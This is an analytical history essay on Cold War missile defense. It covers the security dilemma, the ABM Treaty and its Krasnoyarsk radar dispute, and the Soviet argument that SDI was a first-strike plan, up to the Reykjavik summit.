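A territorial defense is weak evidence of aggressive plans, even where it greatly increases the ability to attack, because greedy and peaceful governments both want their citizens to survive a war. The shield could help a first strike just as much whichever kind of government built it. Jervis made a similar point about the Soviet Union. He thought there was some evidence that it was trying to regain the ability to defend itself, and wrote that this would create a severe security dilemma even if the Soviets had no aggressive purpose.

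Jervis had also observed that states which cannot read a rival's motives tend to assume the worst. Glaser agreed that this would increase hostility but called such reasoning flawed, because an arms purchase that reveals nothing about the buyer's motives should not change a rival's estimate of them. He added that assuming the worst can lead a state to adopt overly provocative policies.

Reasonable governments can still alarm each other. Glaser, drawing on work by Andrew Kydd, noted that a state buying more weapons can look greedy to a rival even if the rival only thinks the state might already feel safe. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons.

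Chamberlain's suspicion was right, but the same reasoning can mislead. At a naval conference in 1930, a Japanese spokesman complained that the United States would let Japan have only 60 percent as many heavy cruisers as it had itself, not 70. He said the Japanese people would think the Americans wanted to keep open the possibility of attacking. American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters, but that did not show that Washington was planning a war.

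A peaceful state may want plainly offensive weapons. Glaser's reasons include promises to defend other countries and the need to retake lost territory. At the 1969 meeting, Nixon suggested that defending cities would make an American first-strike threat more credible if the Soviets pressured US allies. Packard doubted that it would provide a first-strike capability. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he would advocate a missile defense that gave the United States such a capability if he thought it feasible and affordable, "destabilizing or not". Nixon said it wouldn't bother him either. A Soviet analyst who suspected that Washington might welcome a first-strike capability would therefore have been right about Nixon and Wheeler, but would have needed more evidence to conclude that they meant to use it.

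Mistaking a state's motive leads to the wrong response. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) describes the usual advice to deter a greedy state, partly by strengthening one's military advantages. Against an insecure state, the same steps can make matters worse. Glaser had earlier criticized Jervis's models for leaving out states that are both greedy and insecure, which make the choice even harder.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that Jervis's safest world is not the one where states' motives are easiest to read. When the defense has the advantage, every kind of state buys defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to stand out. Montgomery concluded that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if observers can tell offense from defense and neither has the advantage.

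### The case for protecting people

Classifying city defenses as offensive has always had opponents, and their strongest objection is moral. The Atlas Society's article *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense* quotes the strategist Donald Brennan, who wrote in 1969 that "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians". It also cites Fred Iklé's description of nuclear deterrence as resting on "the mass killing of hostages".

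Brennan (1969), in *For the ABM*, supported Safeguard but thought it too small, and urged both superpowers to build much larger defenses designed to protect people instead of missiles. This is a serious answer to Jervis, because a rival with a good shield of its own has less need to threaten anyone's cities. The difficulty is getting there, because in Kent and Thaler's calculations, very large shields on both sides were fairly stable, but medium-sized ones were not.

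*Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) presents a competitive version of the argument. Advocates of "defensive emphasis" held that the Soviet Union would hesitate to attack if the United States seemed much more likely to recover from a nuclear war. One writer quoted in the paper asked whether the Soviets would be any less deterred if a war were expected to kill 20 to 40 million people on each side instead of 100 million. They might well be no less deterred, but a deterrent that depends on recovering better than the enemy gives the enemy a reason to build more weapons.

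*On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026) reprints testimony from the 1980s in which Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the US government, argued for missile defense before Congress. He said one could argue that the government has "an absolute duty" to protect the American people. He added that deterrence might have to work for 30, 50 or 100 years, that nobody could calculate the chance that it would, and that its failure would be catastrophic without defenses. He thought that if defenses showed technical promise, the burden of proof should fall on those who would do without them.

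Gray accepted that a first strike should do better against a shield than a retaliatory strike would. But he asked why Soviet leaders who feared an American attack would expect to gain by striking first, since a shield good enough to frighten them should also spoil their own attack. Like the Heritage Foundation's argument, this answers the fear of a Soviet first strike better than the fear of an American one. Gray warned that a nationwide Soviet defense could give Moscow "a new potential for intimidation", because Soviet leaders might accept more damage than Americans would. Soviet planners could reason the same way about an American defense.

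Payne argues that mutual vulnerability was a theory American civilians developed early in the Cold War, and that US policy later moved away from it. From the mid-1970s Washington openly described some counterforce weapons as necessary for deterrence, and by the mid-1980s it had dropped its declared threat to destroy Soviet society. He thinks critics who still call defenses destabilizing are using a standard that the government has abandoned and that fits poorly with today's more varied opponents. US policy did change, but this gives a rival more reason to worry about American missile defenses, because they now belong to a state that openly values counterforce.

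Evidence can help show whether a particular shield would leave citizens safer once the rival has responded, but it cannot settle whether a government has a duty to protect its citizens, or who should bear the burden of proof when nobody can calculate the risk. Packard doubted that a city defense would make citizens safer, because the Soviets could offset it cheaply with more warheads. The claim that mutual vulnerability is a choice is therefore only partly true. A government can choose to stay vulnerable by not building a shield, but its ability to make itself safe depends on technology, cost and what the other side does.

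Whether rivals share the theory is an empirical question. Gray wrote in 1982 that Soviet military science aimed at surviving a nuclear war whatever the Americans thought about stability. In the 1960s the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had defended anti-missile systems, arguing that they save lives instead of taking them. This is evidence that Soviet leaders did not think their own defenses were dangerous, though they may still have worried about American ones. Generals who plan to survive a nuclear war have their own reason to dislike an enemy's interceptors, which would stop the warheads they mean to use.

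## What did the ABM Treaty limit, and did it work?

In February 1967 Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin told British leaders that he saw no sense in limiting missile defenses while governments kept building nuclear missiles. In May 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses indefinitely. Both countries had already begun building such defenses.

### The first systems

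The US Army's first missile defense, Nike-Zeus, could destroy a few warheads arriving one at a time but could not stop a massive attack, and President Dwight Eisenhower refused to put it into production. Its successor, Nike-X, added a faster short-range interceptor and phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The Soviet Union paraded a large interceptor through Moscow in 1964, according to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*. The system it built around the city eventually had 64 nuclear-armed interceptors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System*.

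The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States needed Nike-X because the Soviets already had a missile defense. Part of their evidence was Tallinn, a Soviet system; American intelligence could not tell at first whether it was meant to stop aircraft, missiles or both. State Department historians note that the Chiefs took this uncertainty as proof of hostile intent. Better information later showed that Tallinn was weak and did not threaten America's ability to retaliate.

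Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed Nike-X. He thought stability should rest on "assured destruction", the ability to destroy much of the other side's society even after absorbing a first strike. He reasoned that Soviet planners would assume the United States would strike first, and would add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million Americans after such a strike. The United States would then have to enlarge its shield and its own missile force. He expected this to go on for two decades and cost each side $30 to 40 billion, without making either safer.

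McNamara's response to Soviet defenses followed the same pattern. The Pentagon had planned to put decoys on its missiles, but nobody could be sure that the decoys would work. He argued instead for MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that could fly to separate targets, because enough real warheads would certainly overwhelm any defense the Soviets could then build.

The Chiefs replied that saving some lives and protecting some of the retaliatory force would justify the expense, and that the Soviet Union could not afford the race McNamara predicted. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson accepted a compromise. The budget included money to produce Nike-X, but he would not spend it while Moscow was willing to negotiate.

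### Kosygin's objection

Kosygin discussed ABMs with Prime Minister Harold Wilson and Foreign Secretary George Brown in London the following month. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) preserves an American official's notes from the British record. Kosygin was indignant that Washington preferred offensive weapons because they were cheaper. He called this "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way".

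He nevertheless accepted much of McNamara's reasoning, saying he understood that one side's defenses stimulate the other side's offensive weapons and that defenses were very costly. But he objected that if governments saved money by not building interceptors, they would spend it on more missiles. He also argued that a country that built defenses without developing its offensive weapons was concerned with defense. This is close to Jervis's view that a state's forces have to be judged together, but it did not describe the Soviet Union, which was building both.

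Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, on June 23 and 25, 1967. Johnson wanted to announce talks on missile defense that same day. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary apparently written in 1968, Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. At lunch, McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, and Kosygin criticized one of McNamara's earlier speeches for taking a "commercial approach". According to a study of past summits in the Reagan Library's collection, Kosygin accused him of taking this approach to a moral problem.

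Kosygin's practical complaint in this exchange was that the Americans wanted to limit defenses while leaving themselves free to build missiles, which Johnson and McNamara both denied. People often retell the exchange as Kosygin insisting that defense is moral, which is a broader claim. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the second day, Johnson said he had delayed deploying a defense to allow time for talks, and asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin again refused to discuss defenses alone. He also saw little hope of progress on arms while the war in Vietnam continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

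In August an American diplomat in Moscow wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the lunch had broken up before McNamara finished making his case. The diplomat also reported that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people instead of privately to Kosygin. The letter was published by the National Security Archive (1967), a research institute that collects declassified documents.

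### Sentinel and Safeguard

With no date for talks and Congress pressing for a defense, McNamara announced Sentinel on September 18, 1967, a "thin" missile defense against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch. He spent most of the speech explaining why a large shield against the Soviet Union would fail and speed up the arms race, and turned to Sentinel at the end.

Sentinel provoked strong public opposition, partly because it would have put nuclear-armed interceptors outside major cities. Nixon's replacement, Safeguard, used the same equipment mainly to protect missile silos and bomber bases. Its long-range interceptor, Spartan, carried a warhead of several megatons so it could destroy targets in space even if it missed by a wide margin. The smaller Sprint had a range of 40 kilometers and attacked warheads inside the atmosphere.

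Many scientists doubted that Safeguard would work. It depended on a few large radars that were much easier to destroy than the silos they were supposed to protect, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could blind the radars. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase by 51 votes to 50. The administration had argued that funding Safeguard would also give Moscow a reason to negotiate, and arms talks began that November.

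### Why did Moscow change its position?

During the talks the two governments nearly exchanged positions. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had refused to discuss limits on defenses unless offensive weapons were also discussed. By 1971 Soviet negotiators wanted to limit missile defense first and leave offensive weapons for later, while the Americans insisted on at least some offensive limits. The two sides settled on a permanent treaty on defenses and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons.

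One explanation is that scientists persuaded the Soviet leadership. American and Soviet scientists had been discussing arms control privately for years. In 1967 Dobrynin indicated that officials in Moscow had been debating the subject at length, and complained that opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that a diplomat could not answer. Scientists could have answered them. But Kosygin already understood in February 1967 how defenses drive an arms race, so ignorance of the argument cannot have held him back.

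Soviet leaders had probably not come to see protection itself as dangerous, either. They kept more than 10,000 interceptor missiles for air defense, while the United States had dismantled most of its air defenses.

Another explanation is that the Soviets feared American technology would produce a better missile defense, which would explain why their negotiators wanted to limit defenses first. The timing offers some support for this. Moscow agreed to go ahead with talks nine months after McNamara announced Sentinel. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia then delayed the start, and the two sides set a new date two months after the Senate vote on Safeguard. But Kosygin had accepted talks in principle in March 1967, before either American program existed.

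Kosygin himself said in London that he did not want to develop missile defenses because they were so expensive, and he told Johnson at Glassboro that he was under great pressure to spend more on peaceful purposes. American MIRVs would have made a large Soviet defense system even more expensive and less useful.

These explanations are compatible, and fear of American technology best accounts for the reversal in the negotiations. But most of this evidence is what Soviet officials told foreigners, so it cannot show which argument mattered most to the leaders who made the decision, or whether officials accepted the treaty for different reasons.

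### The terms

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972, and the US Senate approved it 88 to 2. The main provisions below come from the treaty's full text, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library (1972) has online.

| Article | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| I | Neither side may deploy a territorial defense or provide a base for one. |
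| III | Each side may defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors and 100 launchers in each. Each area has its own limits on radars. |
| V | Neither side may develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Launchers may not fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. |
| VI | Neither side may give other equipment, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop strategic missiles. New early-warning radars must stand on the edge of the country and face outward. |
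| IX | Neither side may transfer these systems to other states or deploy them abroad. |
| XII | Each side checks compliance by its own technical means, and may not interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them. |
| XIII | A joint commission handles questions about compliance. |
| XV | The treaty has no end date. A party may leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. |

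Each permitted area had a radius of 150 kilometers. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not merge into a regional defense, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the treaty. The ban on mobile and space-based systems served a similar purpose, because mobile or orbiting interceptors are not tied to one site.

Article XII relied mainly on satellites for verification. They could photograph launchers and radars but not interceptors stored inside a building, which helps explain why the treaty limited launchers as well as missiles.

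Two years later, a Protocol cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow, and the United States kept the Safeguard site it was building among the missile fields near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Each side could switch once between defending its capital and defending a missile field, but neither did. By 1975 the United States had shut down the Grand Forks site because it had little military value by itself.

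*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared by Henry Kissinger's office in the Nixon administration, predicted that critics would call the permitted silo defense worthless and the permitted defense of Washington useless. It also predicted they would say that the Soviets at least got some protection for Moscow against Chinese, British and French missiles.

The Reagan administration reinterpreted the limits on new technologies in 1985, and in 1997 negotiators agreed on how to distinguish banned defenses from permitted defenses against shorter-range missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

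### Why radars were the guard against breakout

A government preparing for breakout could make interceptors secretly in a factory, but it could not hide the radars it would need to guide them across a whole country. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traced how slowly the Soviet Union built such radars. Two large early-warning radars, at Pechora and Gabala, were ordered in 1975 and began operating in 1984 and 1985. If a state took most of a decade to build the enormous radars its interceptors needed to defend the whole country, its rival would have years to respond.

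Early-warning radars complicated the treaty's limits because both sides wanted them and they could do some of the work of missile-defense radars. The treaty dealt with this by restricting where they could be built and which way they could face. A radar on the border that faces outward can detect incoming warheads, but it cannot track them to targets deep inside the country, and an attacker can strike it early. A radar in the interior that covers the country's own territory might help guide interceptors there.

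Michael Krepon, an arms-control specialist, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that location, radio frequency and design helped distinguish early-warning radars from those that direct interceptors. He conceded that an enemy could quickly destroy large radars in a war. He thought the rules mattered because they eased worst-case fears and let each government show the other that it accepted its own vulnerability. By agreeing where similar equipment could be placed, the two governments created some of the distinguishability that Jervis valued.

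### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American analysts found a radar under construction in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) describes a receiver building that would probably stand 86 meters high. The radar was about 760 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia. Construction had probably been under way for two to two and a half years.

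The photographs also showed that the new radar's antenna leaned back at 20 degrees, the same angle as those of Soviet early-warning radars. The antennas of the radars that managed the defense of Moscow leaned back at 25 or 30 degrees. The analysts concluded that the new radar was for early warning and filled a gap in Soviet coverage.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was still illegal, because the treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, and it met neither condition. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty allowed anywhere. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* pointed out that the radar's orientation suited early warning and was not very useful for following satellites.

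Some Americans drew a more alarming conclusion than the photo analysts had. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported in 1985 that the radar could act as the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defense. According to Krepon, hardliners saw the radar as evidence that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war.

The real reason seems to have been money. The Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 to cover the northeast. Krepon cites a memoir by two former Soviet arms-control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who wrote that a legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have required building in severe weather with no infrastructure. Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose the cheaper site inland.

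The Soviet Union broke a central rule of the treaty for a small military gain. Podvig found that the only American missiles able to exploit the gap in Soviet early-warning radar coverage were Trident I missiles on submarines in the Pacific, which were not accurate enough for counterforce strikes.

Soviet officials admitted the violation privately long before they admitted it in public. In a December 1986 note published by the National Security Archive, one official, Vitaly Katayev, wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI. *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, a November 1987 memorandum also published by the Archive, proposed ways to settle the dispute. It came from six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. They evidently valued the treaty more than the radar, since they suggested that Moscow offer, as a last resort, to dismantle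 the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

The same officials accused the United States of breaking Article VI by putting a new phased-array radar in Greenland and starting another in Britain. Neither place was on the edge of American territory. Washington answered that it was modernizing early-warning radars that had stood there before the treaty. The complaint had some substance because the new radars were much more capable than the old ones, which were there legally.

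The Soviet Union stopped building its radar station near Krasnoyarsk in October 1988. A year later, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" and an open violation of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out. The Soviets were dismantling the station by May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

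The radar rule worked well as an early warning of violations. American satellites found the violation years before the radar could have operated, and the evidence was clear because the rule concerned the radar's location and direction rather than intentions. American supporters of arms control, including McNamara and Gerard Smith, also called the radar a violation.

Getting the violation corrected took much longer. Moscow publicly admitted it six years after it was discovered, and gave way only after Washington refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. The rule that helped peaceful governments recognize each other also made a careless one look aggressive. Moscow had broken it to save money, but in the meantime the violation had looked to many Americans like preparation for breaking out of the treaty.

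### Did the treaty slow the arms race?

According to the treaty's preamble, limiting defenses would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Kissinger told Congress much the same in June 1972, according to the National Security Archive. Neither side built a territorial defense while the treaty was in force, but the offensive arms race continued. The Soviet Union went from about 2,000 strategic warheads in 1972 to about 12,000 in 1990.

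Critics of the treaty say this sixfold increase proves that its logic was wrong. If fear of defenses had been driving the buildup, they argue, removing them should have slowed it. Some also doubt that Moscow ever accepted the bargain. In *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Fisher (1989) argued that Soviet work on strategic defenses barely slowed after 1972.

MIRVs are the hardest development for the treaty's supporters to explain. The National Academies' history attributes the American decision to develop them largely to the Moscow system. But that system's 64 interceptors were too few to account for the thousands of warheads the United States went on to add. American planners had been preparing for the much larger Soviet defense that might follow, and the treaty ruled that out. The United States deployed MIRVs anyway, and the Soviet Union followed. Putting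 more warheads on each missile was a relatively cheap way to cover more targets, including the other side's silos, and that reason remained after the defenses had gone. The Interim Agreement did not prevent the buildup either, because it limited missile launchers, not warheads.

Fear of defenses persisted after 1972, however. Either side could leave the treaty on six months' notice, and planners who worried about breakout had reason to keep extra warheads. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Reagan that even a probable Soviet territorial defense would require more American offensive forces. Some of the growth in offensive forces after 1972 may therefore support the treaty's logic, since it came partly from doubt that the limits would last.

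Each side would probably have built more warheads if the other had been putting up a nationwide shield, as the treaty's supporters suggest. But this counts in the treaty's favor only if the shields would have been built without it. Safeguard, the American system, had passed the Senate by a single vote, most experts agreed that it could not protect the population from a heavy Soviet attack, and the United States soon gave up the one site it was allowed, at Grand Forks. Cost and poor technology might have stopped a larger American system without any treaty. But the Grand Forks site had so little value partly because the treaty prevented it from expanding.

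Warhead totals cannot settle whether the ABM Treaty worked, because they show only what happened with the treaty in place. They do rule out the claim that limits on defenses are enough to stop an offensive buildup, but the limits may still have kept the arms race from becoming worse. Supporters can argue that Washington and Moscow agreed in 1991 to cut their strategic weapons while the limits were still in force, and that neither would have cut so readily if the other had been expanding its missile defenses. But the Cold War was ending by then, which gave both governments a reason to cut their forces with or without the treaty.

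## Why did the Soviet leadership call the Strategic Defense Initiative a first-strike plan?

On March 23, 1983, eleven years after the United States agreed not to build a nationwide missile defense, President Ronald Reagan said he wanted one. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, the closing part of a televised speech, he called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them. Kosygin had told the British something similar in 1967.

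Reagan acknowledged how this might look to Moscow, saying in his speech that defenses "paired with offensive systems" could be "viewed as fostering an aggressive policy", which nobody wanted. But he also promised to keep modernizing American strategic forces, so the two would be paired while the defenses were developed, which he thought would probably take decades. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), 80 percent of the speech was about rearming against the Soviet Union.

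Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied in *Pravda* four days later. His reply appears in *Excerpts From Soviet Statements on BMD*, an appendix to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 study. Andropov said the plan might appeal to people who knew little about the subject, but that the United States was developing its offensive forces to acquire a first-strike capability. Adding a defense that could stop Soviet retaliation was therefore, he said, "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union". Hartman, the American ambassador, called the tone the sharpest from a top Soviet leader for some time in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1983). He also noticed that Andropov did not accuse Reagan of planning to violate the ABM Treaty, although the Soviet news agency TASS had at first.

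### What the program was to build

Nobody had designed a system when Reagan spoke. Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space?*, found that he had decided without consulting his cabinet or the Defense and State departments. SDI, popularly called "Star Wars", became a research program to find out whether a defense could work. In October 1986, White House staff wrote in talking points, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period, that the aim was to show by the early 1990s that effective defenses were feasible. The most promising designs would attack missiles in several layers, during the boost, midcourse and terminal phases.

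The boost layer was the main reason the program considered space-based systems. Many Soviet missile fields lay too far inland for interceptors on land or at sea, so the weapons, or mirrors to aim their beams, would have to orbit overhead. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) reports that researchers were studying lasers, particle beams and satellites with infrared sensors. One proposed laser would have drawn its power from a nuclear explosion. The program also worked on hit-to-kill interceptors. In a June 1984 test, one launched on a modified Minuteman missile destroyed its target.

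### The Soviet argument

Over the next few years Soviet officials and scientists turned Andropov's charge into a longer argument, with four premises:

1. The United States was adding missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos.
2. New American missiles in Europe would cut the warning time before an attack.
3. A shield could stop the few Soviet missiles that survived.
4. Weapons in orbit might also strike targets on the ground.

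They concluded that the shield was part of a plan to strike first.

The claim about accurate missiles was sound. SDI ran alongside a modernization program that Reagan had announced in October 1981. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its documents on SDI, the program included the MX, a new ICBM, and the Trident II, a new submarine missile. Lakoff and York wrote that the Trident II would be about as good as the MX at quickly destroying hardened targets such as silos. Neither missile was in service in 1983, and Americans could fairly answer that the Soviet SS-18 already threatened their silos. This threat explains why the United States wanted the new missiles, but it did not make them less dangerous to Soviet silos.

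The claim about warning time was partly sound. Late in 1983 the United States began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany in response to the Soviet SS-20s that threatened Western Europe. A Pershing II could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, far sooner than an ICBM launched from America. But the United States planned to deploy only 108 of them, and most Soviet missile fields were out of their range. They were a greater threat to command posts, whose loss might delay an order to retaliate.

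A limited missile defense that could not stop a full attack might still stop retaliation from a country whose forces had been weakened by a first strike. *Soviet Views on SDI* (FitzGerald, 1987) quotes a 1983 article by Gerasimov, a senior official at the Novosti news agency, who argued that a missile defense could do almost nothing for a country under surprise attack and was most useful to the attacker.

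Soviet scientists also insisted that the shield would let many missiles through, which seems to contradict the charge that it was part of a first-strike plan. Roald Sagdeyev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, answered that people in command of a shield they knew to be imperfect "might be seduced by the idea of attempting a first strike". The scientist Yevgeny Velikhov similarly wrote that a shield would create an "illusion of advantages" in striking first. This argument reconciles the two claims, but it makes the danger depend on American leaders overestimating what they could achieve. FitzGerald found that Soviet leaders and senior officers had been saying since 1977 that neither side could any longer gain a real first-strike capability, so they were accusing Washington of seeking something they said it could not get.

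The weakest Soviet claim was that orbiting weapons could strike targets on the ground. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, told Reagan that they could do so even if their builders meant them only to destroy missiles. Reagan correctly answered that ballistic missiles could hit those targets faster and more reliably. The atmosphere absorbs X-rays and breaks up particle beams, and a laser that could burn through the thin skin of a rocket would do little damage to a concrete silo. Satellites were a more realistic target because they follow predictable paths. A weapon able to hit a rising missile could probably also destroy the satellites that would warn Moscow of an attack.

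Even if all four premises had been true, they would have shown what the United States might become able to do, not what it planned. By Glaser's reasoning, the decision to pursue the Strategic Defense Initiative was weak evidence of aggressive plans.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, made a better case on Moscow television in January 1985. He told viewers that the Americans said they had no intention of attacking, so the Soviet Union would have to rely on Washington's conscience. He had asked the Americans whether they would accept such an assurance if the Soviets were building the shield. His argument does not depend on a secret American plan to attack, so even a sincere denial does not answer it.

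### Nitze's criteria

Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator advising the administration, tried to address some of these worries in a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985. He said that the United States would deploy a defense only if it could survive a direct attack and was "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defense had to cost less than adding the weapons needed to overcome it.

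Both tests address real dangers. Fragile satellites would tempt each side to shoot first in a crisis, and a shield that a rival could cheaply overwhelm would provoke the buildup McNamara had predicted. Kent's 1964 study suggested that the second test would be very hard to pass.

But the criteria could not reassure Moscow about a first strike. The Soviet Union could neither destroy a shield that met them nor afford to overwhelm it, and Soviet planners had most reason to fear that kind of shield while the United States still had accurate missiles. Nitze wanted to address this by cutting offensive weapons as defenses grew, preferably by agreement, but the United States would decide for itself whether its shield met the criteria.

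### The broad and narrow readings of the treaty

The two readings differed over Article V, which banned developing, testing or deploying missile defenses in space. Under the narrow reading, which American governments had followed since 1972, the ban covered every kind of technology, so the United States could study a space laser in a laboratory but could not test a prototype in orbit. Under the broad reading, the ban covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, so the United States could develop and test space lasers.

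The Heritage Foundation made the legal case for the broad reading of the ABM Treaty in a paper in April 1985. Article II describes missile defenses as "currently" consisting of interceptors, launchers and radars. In a separate statement, the two sides had agreed that if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared in the future, limits on them "would be subject to discussion". The foundation argued that if the treaty already banned such systems, there would be nothing to discuss. It also quoted Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, who had told the Senate in 1972 that the treaty did not prohibit development work on new technologies such as lasers.

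The narrow reading is more convincing. Article II defines a missile defense by its job of countering strategic missiles, and the word "currently" suggests that the equipment it lists was only an example. Smith's remark about lasers also fits the narrow reading, because the treaty let both sides develop new technologies for fixed sites on land. He had also testified that the ban on development took effect once field testing of a prototype began. The Heritage paper conceded that several American officials had made remarks supporting the narrow reading.

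In June 1985 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, accused Washington of trying to change the meaning of the ABM Treaty. He had good evidence for this by October, when Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, endorsed the broad reading on television. After Congress and allies protested, the administration said that the broad reading was justified but that SDI would stay within the narrow one. The program was therefore legal on either reading, but the narrow limits now depended on American policy, which a president could change at will. The Americans had their own grounds for distrust, since the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was illegal on any reading.

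### Geneva, November 1985

Reagan and Gorbachev met for the first time in Geneva six weeks later. Both accepted the idea of cutting strategic weapons by half. Reagan proposed limits of 4,500 warheads on ballistic missiles and 1,500 cruise missiles on bombers. Gorbachev wanted both sides to ban weapons in space first, and he offered full verification of the ban.

According to the State Department's *Reagan-Gorbachev Meeting* (1985), Gorbachev argued that since any shield could be pierced, SDI made sense only as a defense against retaliation. He also warned that a shield with seven layers would leave important decisions to computers while political leaders sat in bunkers.

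Gorbachev was less certain about American motives in private than in public. In June he had told Soviet television viewers that the initiative was meant to guarantee an unpunished nuclear strike. According to the State Department record of the second day, he told Reagan that he did not know what lay behind the American position. He suspected that the Americans hoped for military superiority, and perhaps a first-strike capability. He also passed on a Soviet scientist's theory that the real purpose was $600 billion to $1 trillion of new military spending. He did not suggest that Reagan was against peace, but said the Soviet Union had to consider the worst case.

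Reagan answered mainly by offering to share the technology. He said that neither side should deploy a defense before the other, and that both should reduce their offensive weapons so that neither gained a first-strike advantage. In making this offer, he accepted much of the Soviet argument. While the two leaders were out for a walk, Secretary of State George Shultz told Soviet officials that a one-sided move to defense would be destabilizing.

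The Soviets doubted that the Americans would keep the promise. Georgy Korniyenko, the first deputy foreign minister, asked how anyone could know what an American administration would do 10 or 15 years later, once the weapons existed. McFarlane admitted that no administration could bind its successors, but pointed out that the two countries had continued to observe SALT II, an unratified treaty on offensive weapons. Six months later Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the treaty's limits.

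Sharing missile defenses might not have made the Soviets safe. Velikhov had argued that space-based shields on both sides would be more dangerous than one alone, because each side could then hope to gain by striking first. Kent and Thaler's later calculations gave this some support, at least for medium-sized shields. Sharing would also be awkward for the giver, since detailed knowledge of a defense helps a rival defeat it. Gorbachev objected that the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies.

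Reagan also said SDI was only research, and that nobody knew whether a defense was possible. Gorbachev replied that this meant the United States was trying to find out whether space weapons were possible. Reagan offered to open American laboratories so Soviet scientists could see that nobody was developing offensive weapons there. Gorbachev agreed to open laboratories, but only after a ban on space weapons, and said researchers would probably find things they had not expected. Visitors could check a laboratory's current work, but not how the government would later use the results.

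Gorbachev asked Reagan, with some emotion, why he would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan said that no individual could tell the American people to rely on his personal faith rather than on sound defense. Gromyko had given much the same reason for refusing to rely on Washington's conscience.

### Reykjavik, October 1986

Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, 1986. Gorbachev proposed halving all strategic weapons, including the SS-18s, and removing American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both countries to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to keep tests of space-based defenses inside laboratories.

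That afternoon, according to the State Department record, Reagan offered a treaty under which both sides would eliminate ballistic missiles and share the benefits of defense. This was his best answer to the first-strike charge, because it would remove the missiles that made a shield threatening. But Gorbachev said he could not take the promise to share seriously when the United States would not even give the Soviets milk factories. He also said that SDI was not a military concern at present, and that the Soviet response would differ in kind from the American program.

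By the end of the next day the two sides had exchanged written proposals that were surprisingly close. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1986) gives the texts. Gorbachev added the last Soviet point in the table during the meeting.

| | Last Soviet proposal | Last American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaving the ABM Treaty** | Neither side may for ten years | Neither side may for ten years |
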